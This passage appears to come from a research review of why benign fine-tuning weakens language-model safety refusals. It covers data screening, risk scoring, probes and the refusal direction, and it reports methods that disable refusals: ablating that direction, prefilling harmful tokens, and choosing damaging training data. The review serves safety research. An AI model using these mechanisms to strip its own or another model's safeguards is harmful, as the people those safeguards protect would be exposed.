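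Real corpora in rare languages are often less neutral than a recipe. If most of the available text in a language is scripture translations or century-old newspapers, speaker inference predicts that a model fine-tuned on it will express religious or dated opinions, much as with the bird names. A machine-translated copy of Alpaca would instead be written in the assistant's voice. Fine-tuning on an English translation of the same text can help show whether the language or the kind of writer causes the change. If the old newspapers change the model's opinions equally in English, the cause is the kind of writer.

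A change in values may also be easier to detect in the training language. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts were from the training prompts inside the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, answers to more distant prompts were less misaligned, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve settings. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found more misalignment when their questions used the format of the training data. Both results come from harmful or deliberately suggestive data. If they carry over to ordinary text, the values of a model trained on Amharic newspapers could appear changed mostly in Amharic, and an English test would understate the change.

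## Screening training data for risk before use

Before training on benign data, such as Amharic recipes or manuals for a rare machine, reading the examples does little to help a developer predict how much the data will weaken refusals, because the examples contain nothing harmful. Of the other warning signs researchers have studied, the format of the examples has the best support so far.

### Format as a warning sign

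The table lists Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on their seven main models by dataset. Refusals count as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points.

| Dataset | Style | LoRA runs with weakened refusals | Smallest and largest change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | instruction | 21 of 21 | +10.8 to +58.3 |
| Dolly | instruction | 18 of 21 | +2.4 to +56.9 |
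| Code-Alpaca | instruction | 15 of 21 | +5.9 to +67.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | task | 3 of 21 | −2.8 to +34.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | task | 0 of 21 | −5.6 to +3.8 |

The nine instruction-style runs that stayed below the threshold all used Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B or Qwen3-14B. The three arithmetic runs that crossed it all used OLMo-2-13B.

Format is a much better predictor of whether refusals will weaken than of how much. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. For 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some seeds crossed the ten-point threshold, so a developer who tests a dataset with a single run could wrongly clear it. The test runs can be short, though. Among the first-seed runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps and 18 after 50, compared with 22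 after all 200.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, had already found that the two styles differ. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of seven task-style datasets, including arithmetic, yes-or-no questions and sentence completion. In their usual format, none of the datasets raised compliance with AdvBench requests above 0%. They contrast this with the much higher rates Qi and colleagues found after training on Alpaca and Dolly, but Qi's team used different requests and a different judge, so the true gap between the two styles may be smaller.

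Eiras and colleagues ran a better test, keeping the content of each exercise but having a language model rewrite it as an instruction with a fully written answer. GPT-3.5 complied with 0.2% of AdvBench requests after training on practical everyday problems in their original format, and with 29.4% after training on the rewritten version. The rewritten examples also varied more in wording, so the test doesn't show which feature of the format caused the increase, but it does rule out the subject matter. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged fewer than 1% of the examples in any version of the datasets, so a filter for harmful content would have let nearly all of them through.

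However, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results showed that task-style data are not always safe. *Unforgotten Safety* reports safety losses after fine-tuning on such data, but these are harder to interpret because the paper's link for Llama 2 leads to the base version, which has had no safety training.

Ordinary safety tests can give misleading results after task-style training, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the test in the format of the training task. For example, a model trained on multiple-choice questions would be tested with harmful requests in multiple-choice form, which is closer to how people will use it.

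These results suggest that fine-tuning on an Amharic translation of Alpaca is riskier than fine-tuning on Amharic vocabulary exercises, regardless of any effect of the language itself. This is an extrapolation, because both studies used English datasets.

### Unusual examples and similar examples

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about which benign data do the most damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, attribute the damage to outliers, the examples that differ most from the rest of an ordinary dataset. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples, and GPT-4 rated its answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average was 1.18 before training. It hardly changed after training on random examples (1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly), but rose to 3.47 and 3.71 after training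 on outliers. Training on openly harmful examples gave an average of 3.55.

Part of this result again comes from format. With the team's first measure of unusualness, more than 90% of the outliers had very short answers. Randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also weakened refusals, although the resulting model tended to reply in a word or two. Guan and colleagues' explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and very short answers train little beyond those tokens. After the team corrected for length, the outliers still did far more damage than random examples.

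In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety training data. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so the team built its own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2. For each fine-tuning task, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were the most similar to the task's data, the least similar, or a random mix, judging similarity by the data's representations inside a model. They then fine-tuned each model on the task, which was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

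| Model and later task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
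| 13B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest rate in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be chance even though most of the gaps are small. The evidence that high similarity is harmful is weaker, because the most similar data did worse than a random mix in only five rows. The largest gap, 10.3 points, also overstates the effect, because the 13B models trained on the most similar 5,000 examples were already less safe before the later task. They averaged 16.7% unsafe answers, compared with 10.3% for the models trained on the least similar examples.

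The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 7B model gave 32.3% unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, lower than with any of the subsets. The SAMSum results also suggest that format is an unreliable guide to risk, since SAMSum damaged the safety of the 13B models more than Alpaca did, even though summarizing conversations is a narrow task.

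Both claims can be true because they concern different comparisons. Guan and colleagues compare examples within one dataset while holding the safety training fixed, whereas Hsiung and colleagues vary the safety training and hold the later dataset fixed. For example, a question about medicines could be an outlier in Alpaca because its answer is one word long, and still be close to the safety data because of its topic.

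Hsiung and colleagues also found that 100 Alpaca examples that closely resembled one another, all asking for lists, did more damage than 100 chosen for their resemblance to harmful examples. This result is harder to reconcile with the outlier claim, because a tight cluster is nearly the opposite of a set of outliers. One possible explanation is that a small dataset does more damage if its answers all begin in much the same way, as lists and one-word answers do.

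Neither study measured rarity. A Hausa recipe would be an outlier in an English dataset but typical in a dataset of Hausa recipes, and it would probably be far from English safety examples in both. If Hausa text is unusual enough for the model to treat it as an outlier, the recipe should be riskier than its English translation. The surprise explanation predicts the same for values. If similarity to the safety data matters more, the recipe's distance from that data should make it less risky than the translation. Hawkins and colleagues compared nine languages and found no sign that rarer ones are riskier, but the comparison was too small to settle the question.

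### Scoring each example by the change it causes

Format and similarity describe whole datasets, but scoring each example would let a developer remove the riskiest ones and keep the rest. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* bases an example's score on the direction in which training on it shifts the model's weights.

The team first trained one copy of the model on pairs of safer and less safe answers and another on harmful examples. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety direction and a danger direction, respectively. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary Dolly examples, and its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Most of that movement happened while the model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly.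 This fits the idea of a safety basin with an abrupt edge.

To score an example z, the method calculates how a single training step on z would change each weight matrix m that LoRA adapts. It scales this change to length one, which gives uₘ(z). With dₘ and sₘ as the danger and safety directions for the same matrix, also of length one, the score is

risk(z) = Σₘ [uₘ(z) · dₘ − uₘ(z) · sₘ]

Each product is a cosine between −1 and 1. If the step has a cosine of 0.05 with the danger direction and −0.02 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.07 to the score. A positive total means training on the example moves the model more toward the harmful copy than the safe one.

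A first-order approximation shows what kind of example scores high. Before the scaling, and for small changes in the weights, the difference between the two products is proportional to

L(z; safe copy) − L(z; harmful copy)

where L is the loss on the example's answer. An example is therefore risky if the harmful copy predicts its answer better than the safe copy does, even when the answer is about soup.

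The scaling keeps short answers, which produce large updates, from dominating the ranking. To test the ranking, the team took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group for ten passes. The table shows the percentage of the 550 CatQA questions that drew an answer Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

| Model and dataset | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
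|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The differences between the first and last columns are larger than the variation between seeds that Cao and colleagues measured with LoRA. Differences between neighboring groups are less certain because the published table doesn't show the spread between runs. The team repeated the test with a second danger direction, built from other harmful data. Across both versions, the rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 settings. Five competing methods produced this pattern in only 2 of 30 settings.

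One of the competing methods, Guan and colleagues' outlier score, did not consistently rank groups of 1,000 examples by the damage they did in any of its six settings. In three of them, the most unusual group did less damage than the least unusual one. Unusualness is therefore a poor guide to the risk of most examples in a dataset, though this doesn't refute the original finding, which concerned only the 100 most extreme examples.

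Scores from a small model can help screen data for a larger one. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly by risk for the 14B and 32B versions. They worked for Llama-3.1-8B too, but 28.0% of that model's answers were unsafe even after fine-tuning on the lowest-risk group. A low score means that an example is less risky than others in the dataset, not that it is safe to use.

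### Removing risky examples from a large dataset

In practice, a developer would remove the riskiest examples from a mixed dataset instead of training on one group at a time. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did this with Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset of 939,343 examples. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to compare each example's gradient with those of known unsafe answers, then removed the most similar 20%. Scoring the dataset took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

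Attacks that added automatically optimized strings of text to harmful requests succeeded less often against three small models trained on the remaining data, with three seeds each, than against the same models trained on all of Tulu 3. The success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Using a judge model to read the examples and remove the same number barely helped, with rates of 47.3% for Qwen, 39% for Llama and 46% for Olmo.

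The gradient method more often removed simple coding requests, arithmetic told as a story, and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that they have not established this. Length alone cannot explain the pattern, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 largest parts of the dataset. Retraining after removing only the solutions with crashed programs would show whether they contribute to the damage.

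Tulu 3 also contains two multilingual collections, Aya and WildChat. In both, the method removed a higher share of English examples than of examples in other major languages. If rarity made examples risky, we would expect the opposite. But the comparison covers only major languages. The unsafe reference answers also come from an English dataset, so English examples may have scored higher because they are in the same language.

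### Whether the scores work in low-resource languages

No published study appears to have tested one of these scores on a dataset written entirely in a low-resource language. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* used only Alpaca and Dolly. Two separate methods from 2026 are called DataShield. The June *DataShield* (2026) scores examples by how much they promote compliance and avoids compute-heavy gradient calculations. The July *DataShield* (2026) combines signals from several models and leaves multilingual data and specialized fields to future work.

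The nearest thing to a test comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*. They found that the layers with the most influence on safe answers differ between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 matters in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stand out in Japanese and Korean. Their score compares an example's representation r in a given layer with the average representations of known unsafe and safe examples:

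s(x) = cos(r, unsafe average) − cos(r, safe average)

The method takes the value for one shared layer, which matters across languages, and adds the average for layers specific to the example's language. It has such layers for only 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, and uses the shared layer alone for any other language.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the 20% of examples with the lowest scores and compared them with models trained on a random 20%. The models trained on low-scoring data gave 61% fewer harmful answers on average. The reduction was about 82% for a collection in 12 languages but only about 39% for Aya, which covers 65.

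This method has no language-specific layers for at least 47 of Aya's languages, which might explain the weaker result, but the two collections also differ in content, so the cause is unclear. One of the safety tests used Deng and colleagues' set of requests, which includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but the main results combine its languages into one figure. Li and colleagues warn that the score may be biased for languages with little text.

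Scores based on weight changes may underestimate the risk of examples in low-resource languages. When a model trains on Hausa, much of each update may serve to make Hausa words more likely, whatever the example is about. That part would be mostly unrelated to a danger direction built from English data, so it would bring the cosine between the update and that direction closer to zero. Hausa examples could then score lower than their English translations and still do as much damage. A filter applied to a mixed collection would then remove the English examples and keep the Hausa ones.

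A developer could check whether a risk score works in Hausa by scoring the same 5,000 instructions in English and in Hausa, then training separate models on the highest- and lowest-scoring thousand in each language. If it does, the two Hausa models should differ in harmful compliance about as much as the two English ones. The developer would need to test all four models in both languages.

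## Does the model forget what is harmful, or stop acting on it

A fine-tuned chat model that explains how to rob a bank may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It may also still distinguish them internally as well as before, but refuse less often. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that forgetting is the cause. Testing this requires measurements inside the model, because the refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

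The two cases call for different repairs. A model that had forgotten how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have to relearn this from examples of both on many subjects, and in a low-resource language a developer would first have to write most of those examples. A model that could still tell them apart would only need to connect that ability to refusing again, and a handful of examples might be enough. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples a model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use its harmfulness signal to block harmful requests before it answers.

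### The refusal direction and the harmfulness probe

Hawkins and colleagues tracked the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the same kind of difference to control refusals. They calculated it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, in each layer and at the tokens of the chat template that follow the user's message. The version that controlled refusals best, r, is the refusal direction. If r̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, removing the direction from an activation x means replacing x with

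x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx)

Removing a single direction, r, from the internal activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters made them refuse harmful requests much less often. Adding r made the models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying the poses might strain the body.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, but steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses the same subtraction to study other languages.

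The refusal direction also doesn't necessarily represent harmfulness itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply, while those just before the answer clustered by whether the model would refuse.

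To test the two directions, the team then added a question to the end of harmless prompts, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", though the same steering makes a model refuse an ordinary prompt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, so they are almost at right angles.

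A harmfulness probe is a simple classifier that turns an activation into a score, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The usual measure of how well it separates them is

d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores within each group, pooled across the two. If the averages are 10 and 0 and s is 2, then d′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 5 and raises s to 2.6, d′ falls to about 1.9, or 38% of its original value.

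### Readings from 138 fine-tuned models

Before any fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues fitted probes to every layer of eight chat models to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They used 432 requests of each kind for fitting and set aside 288 of each for testing. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. This tests whether the distinction is still where it was in the original model, since a new probe fitted to each version might have found it even if fine-tuning had rearranged it.

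They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word. They divided each version's d′ by the original model's, so 1 means no change, and took the median over most of the later layers.

At the end of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In every version, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In versions with weakened refusals, a typical request's activation shifted by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction remained intact.

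Just before the answer, the median ratio was 0.38 in the 84 versions whose harmful compliance had risen by at least ten points, compared with 0.87 in the other 54. Across all versions, the ratio tended to be lower where compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87, compared with 0.16 at the end of the request. The ratio just before the answer matched a model's behavior even when the type of dataset was a poor guide to it. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems rarely weakens refusals, but it did in OLMo-2-13B, and those versions had the lowest ratios of all the LoRA runs, between 0.20 and 0.23.

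The bank-robbery request, for example, scored 1.02 just before the answer in the original Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is that model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model began to set out a plan. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, it scored 1.01 and the model refused. The probe, applied at the end of the request, still classified it as harmful in both fine-tuned models.

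Scores for other requests changed by very different amounts in the same Alpaca-trained model. The score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information was 0.97 before training and 0.99 after, and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, yet the model still advised against it. The score therefore reflects a tendency to refuse but does not determine whether the model will refuse a particular request.

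Scores for harmless requests hardly changed, but d′ fell because scores for harmful requests moved toward them, some much further than others. This narrowed the gap between the two groups and widened the spread among harmful requests. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones at least 98% of the time, so a lower threshold would have separated the groups again.

The table gives the median ratios for several versions of the test, divided by whether the fine-tuning had weakened refusals.

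| Probe | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | Before the answer, weakened | Before the answer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe, unchanged | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe fitted to each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Nonlinear probe, unchanged | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Original probe, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
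| Control probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The control in the last row is a probe for whether a request is long or short, which is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, so we should expect activations at that token to change whether or not refusals weaken. The length probe did lose some of its separation there, but only a little more where refusals had weakened. The harmfulness probe lost less than the length probe where refusals survived and more where they did not, so general change at this token cannot explain its pattern.

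The change also came early. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median ratio was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen less than half as much as it eventually would.

### What the probes leave open

These measurements show that the models in these runs could still separate the test's harmful requests from its harmless ones, so losing that ability does not explain why they started complying. Behavior in another experiment suggests the same, since Heimann and Jacob's arithmetic-trained model refused both harmful and harmless requests less often.

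A probe shows what information can be read from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The drift just before the answer may cause the extra compliance, or both may result from some other change. A more direct test would be to alter the activations at that token in a fine-tuned model and check whether its refusals return.

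The surviving signal also doesn't show that the safety training survived. Cao and colleagues cite two studies in which probes could separate harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have had no safety training. The distinction at the end of the request may therefore come from pretraining, in which case it would survive even if fine-tuning removed everything that safety training had added.

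The near-perfect separation is also partly due to the test itself. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca and Dolly, so a probe could separate them by style. Matching requests by length made no difference. Requests from collections not used to train the probes were harder to classify, even with the original models. For these, the ratio at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusals had weakened, so the models may have lost some finer distinctions.

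This weakens the case for using the probe as a filter. With the original threshold, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from the new collections. The probe just before the answer flagged 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. It is also the probe that fine-tuning disturbs. Zhao and colleagues had better results with a filter based on clusters of activations. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 18% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

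Asif and Mohammadi Amiri give a more pessimistic account, in which fine-tuning displaces the structure that supports refusals. They described refusal with several directions instead of one and measured how far the space spanned by those directions rotated during training. The rotation grew as refusals failed. But they trained on ten harmful examples, which directly teach a model to comply, so their results may not apply to benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' refitted probes suggest that benign fine-tuning also causes some displacement. Just before the answer, refitting raised the median ratio from 0.38 to 0.67, so part of the information had only changed its form, but refitting did not recover the rest.

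### Safety training in the first few words

One explanation for the change appearing just before the answer is that safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also compared the chat model with its base version, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

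A refusal's opening words can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. Conversely, the safety-trained chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when its answers were started with the first five tokens of a harmful one.

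Benign fine-tuning could disturb these openings by accident. A chat model assigns high probability to beginning an ordinary answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Responses in many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer, so the loss on the first tokens is high and the first training steps sharply change how the model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that this also changes how refusals begin.

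Ten steps of fine-tuning on SAMSum's conversation summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and ten steps on exercises in writing database queries (SQL) raised it to 13.6%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%. Most of the damage therefore came at the very start, which fits the explanation that the model stops acting on what it knows is harmful rather than forgetting it.

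If this account is right, keeping the first tokens close to the original model should protect refusals. The team tested this by giving each token's gradient the weight

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the token under the original and the current model. At first the two are equal and w is 1. Suppose that training has raised a token's probability tenfold. With β = 2, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, w is then about 0.02 and the token has almost no further influence. With β = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, w is still 0.89. The first token had a β of 0.5.

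With this protection, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 3.2% instead of 23.4%. But the protected runs also had a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. A separate comparison isolates the warm-up's effect. The table gives harmfulness rates in percent. The starting rate was 1.5%.

| Training method | SAMSum | SQL | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
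| Ordinary | 23.4 | 15.4 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8 | 3.3 | 89.4 |
| First tokens protected | 23.1 | 2.0 | 29.1 |
| First tokens protected, with warm-up | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

When models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, protecting the first tokens clearly helped and warm-up alone did nothing. On benign data, warm-up accounted for nearly all of the improvement for SAMSum, and either measure was enough for SQL. The benign results support the claim that large early steps do the damage, but they are much weaker evidence that it occurs through the first tokens in particular. Warm-up also does not always prevent the damage, since Cao and colleagues used a short one and many of their models still lost refusals.

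This account predicts that two datasets with the same content should do different amounts of harm if their answers begin differently. Cao and colleagues' readings are compatible with this, because the activations changed at the token where refusals and harmless openings compete. However, activations at that token also moved in versions that kept refusing, by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Learning new openings cannot be enough to weaken refusals, so the direction of the change must matter.

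### A pull back toward pretraining

Another account treats safety training as a thin layer over a much larger body of learning, to which the model tends to return. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs in series. When something pulls on both, the stiffer spring stretches less. In the analogy, stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset:

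size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ constant

If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, a small amount of new training should disturb the model's fit to the safety data a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The proof behind this formula treats the model as an ideal compressor of all its data at once, including the new examples. Real fine-tuning uses only the new examples, without pretraining data to preserve the old fit, so the formula is better understood as an analogy than as a forecast. Ji and colleagues also define the rebound for training that deliberately reverses alignment, not for training on recipes.

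Bach and colleagues provide some evidence from benign data. They fine-tuned chat models on parts of the Dolly dataset, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the original chat model and the pretrained model.

| Model and training examples | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from original chat model |
|---|---|---|
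| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, near-median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, near-median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning on the examples that damaged refusals most also left both models closest to their pretrained versions. But Llama was still much closer to the chat model than to the pretrained one, so it had reverted only slightly, if at all. The team also compared the gradients' direction with the direction from the chat model's weights to the pretrained weights. The match was slightly better for the damaging examples in the final layer, but not in the middle layers, and the team describes this evidence as preliminary.

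A closer resemblance appears after training on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model and a chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models gave similarly high probabilities to an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous people, while the original chat model gave it a much lower one. After the phrase "I wish I could", the original chat model favored words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over words that included "control" and "erase". This evidence comes from one model family, and insecure code is not benign data.

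If fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained state, the model should lose other habits it learned after pretraining along with its refusals. Ji and colleagues also report that this pull, which they call elasticity, grows with model size. Cao and colleagues did not find that pattern with benign data. On the three instruction-style datasets, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 24 points in Qwen3-8B, 17 in Qwen3-14B and 15 in Qwen3-32B. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen's developer trained the two smaller models partly on outputs of larger ones. The amount of data alone also doesn't explain why 1,600 everyday instructions weakened refusals and 1,600 medical exam questions did not.

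The probe readings can't show whether this account is correct. If the base model already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, a model that reverted completely would still have that distinction at the end of the request but would lose the refusals that safety training had attached to it. A more informative test would be to fit the same probes to the base model and compare its reading just before the answer with the fine-tuned model's.

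### The geometry of the safety loss

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that refusals depend on a narrow route from the model's internal signal for harmfulness to its output, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this route but leaves the signal in place. They looked for the fragile part of the model in its weights by measuring, as the theory of forgetting would suggest, how sharply the safety loss curves around the current weights.

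Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, then trained all of its weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 0% to 59.6%. When the standard chat model was trained on the same 100 examples, its rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The score of a model trained for a science test changed less, falling from 90.9% to 77.4%.

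As in SafeAnchor, the team estimated curvature with the Fisher matrix, here computed on refusals. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. Before the extra training, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, so safety depended on fewer directions than answering science questions did. Safety training then reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold there for science questions.

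The rise could be a consequence of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Gradients grow as a word's probability falls. If the probability of a refusal's first word drops from 99% to 90%, the gradient on the model's score for that word becomes ten times as large, and its contribution to the Fisher matrix a hundred times as large. Any training that made refusals less likely would therefore tend to raise the measured sharpness. This does not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

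The team also used the logit lens, which decodes each layer's activations as if they were the model's output. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful requests still leave a trace, though a weaker one, just before the answer.

In a further experiment, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. If m is the gap between the scores for refusal and compliant words, the effect of copying a layer is

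(m after copying − m of fine-tuned model) / (m of safe model − m of fine-tuned model)

Copying the last layer's activation closed 96.9% of the gap, and the paper concludes that the last layer is the main cause of the change in behavior. But copying this activation would close nearly the whole gap no matter where in the model the change began, because the last layer's output goes through only one normalization step before becoming the scores for the next word.

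Cao and colleagues' readings suggest that it begins earlier. Versions with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. Their LoRA runs also changed only the attention weights, whereas Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the sharpening in the feed-forward part of the last layer. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals without changing any weights in that part, though it may still change what that part computes.

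On this account, the damage is confined to a narrow route, so repair should be quick. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. This rapid recovery would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful. But it is good evidence for this account only if the repaired model still helps with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse indiscriminately. The team found that general test scores mostly held up after the repair, but these scores do not measure unnecessary refusals.

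They also started the fine-tuned models' answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the model with the most safety training, this cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. They reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge. But a similar phrase produced just as large a drop in the base Llama 2 model, which had never had any safety training. The fine-tuned models may have kept only the ability to finish a refusal once it has begun.

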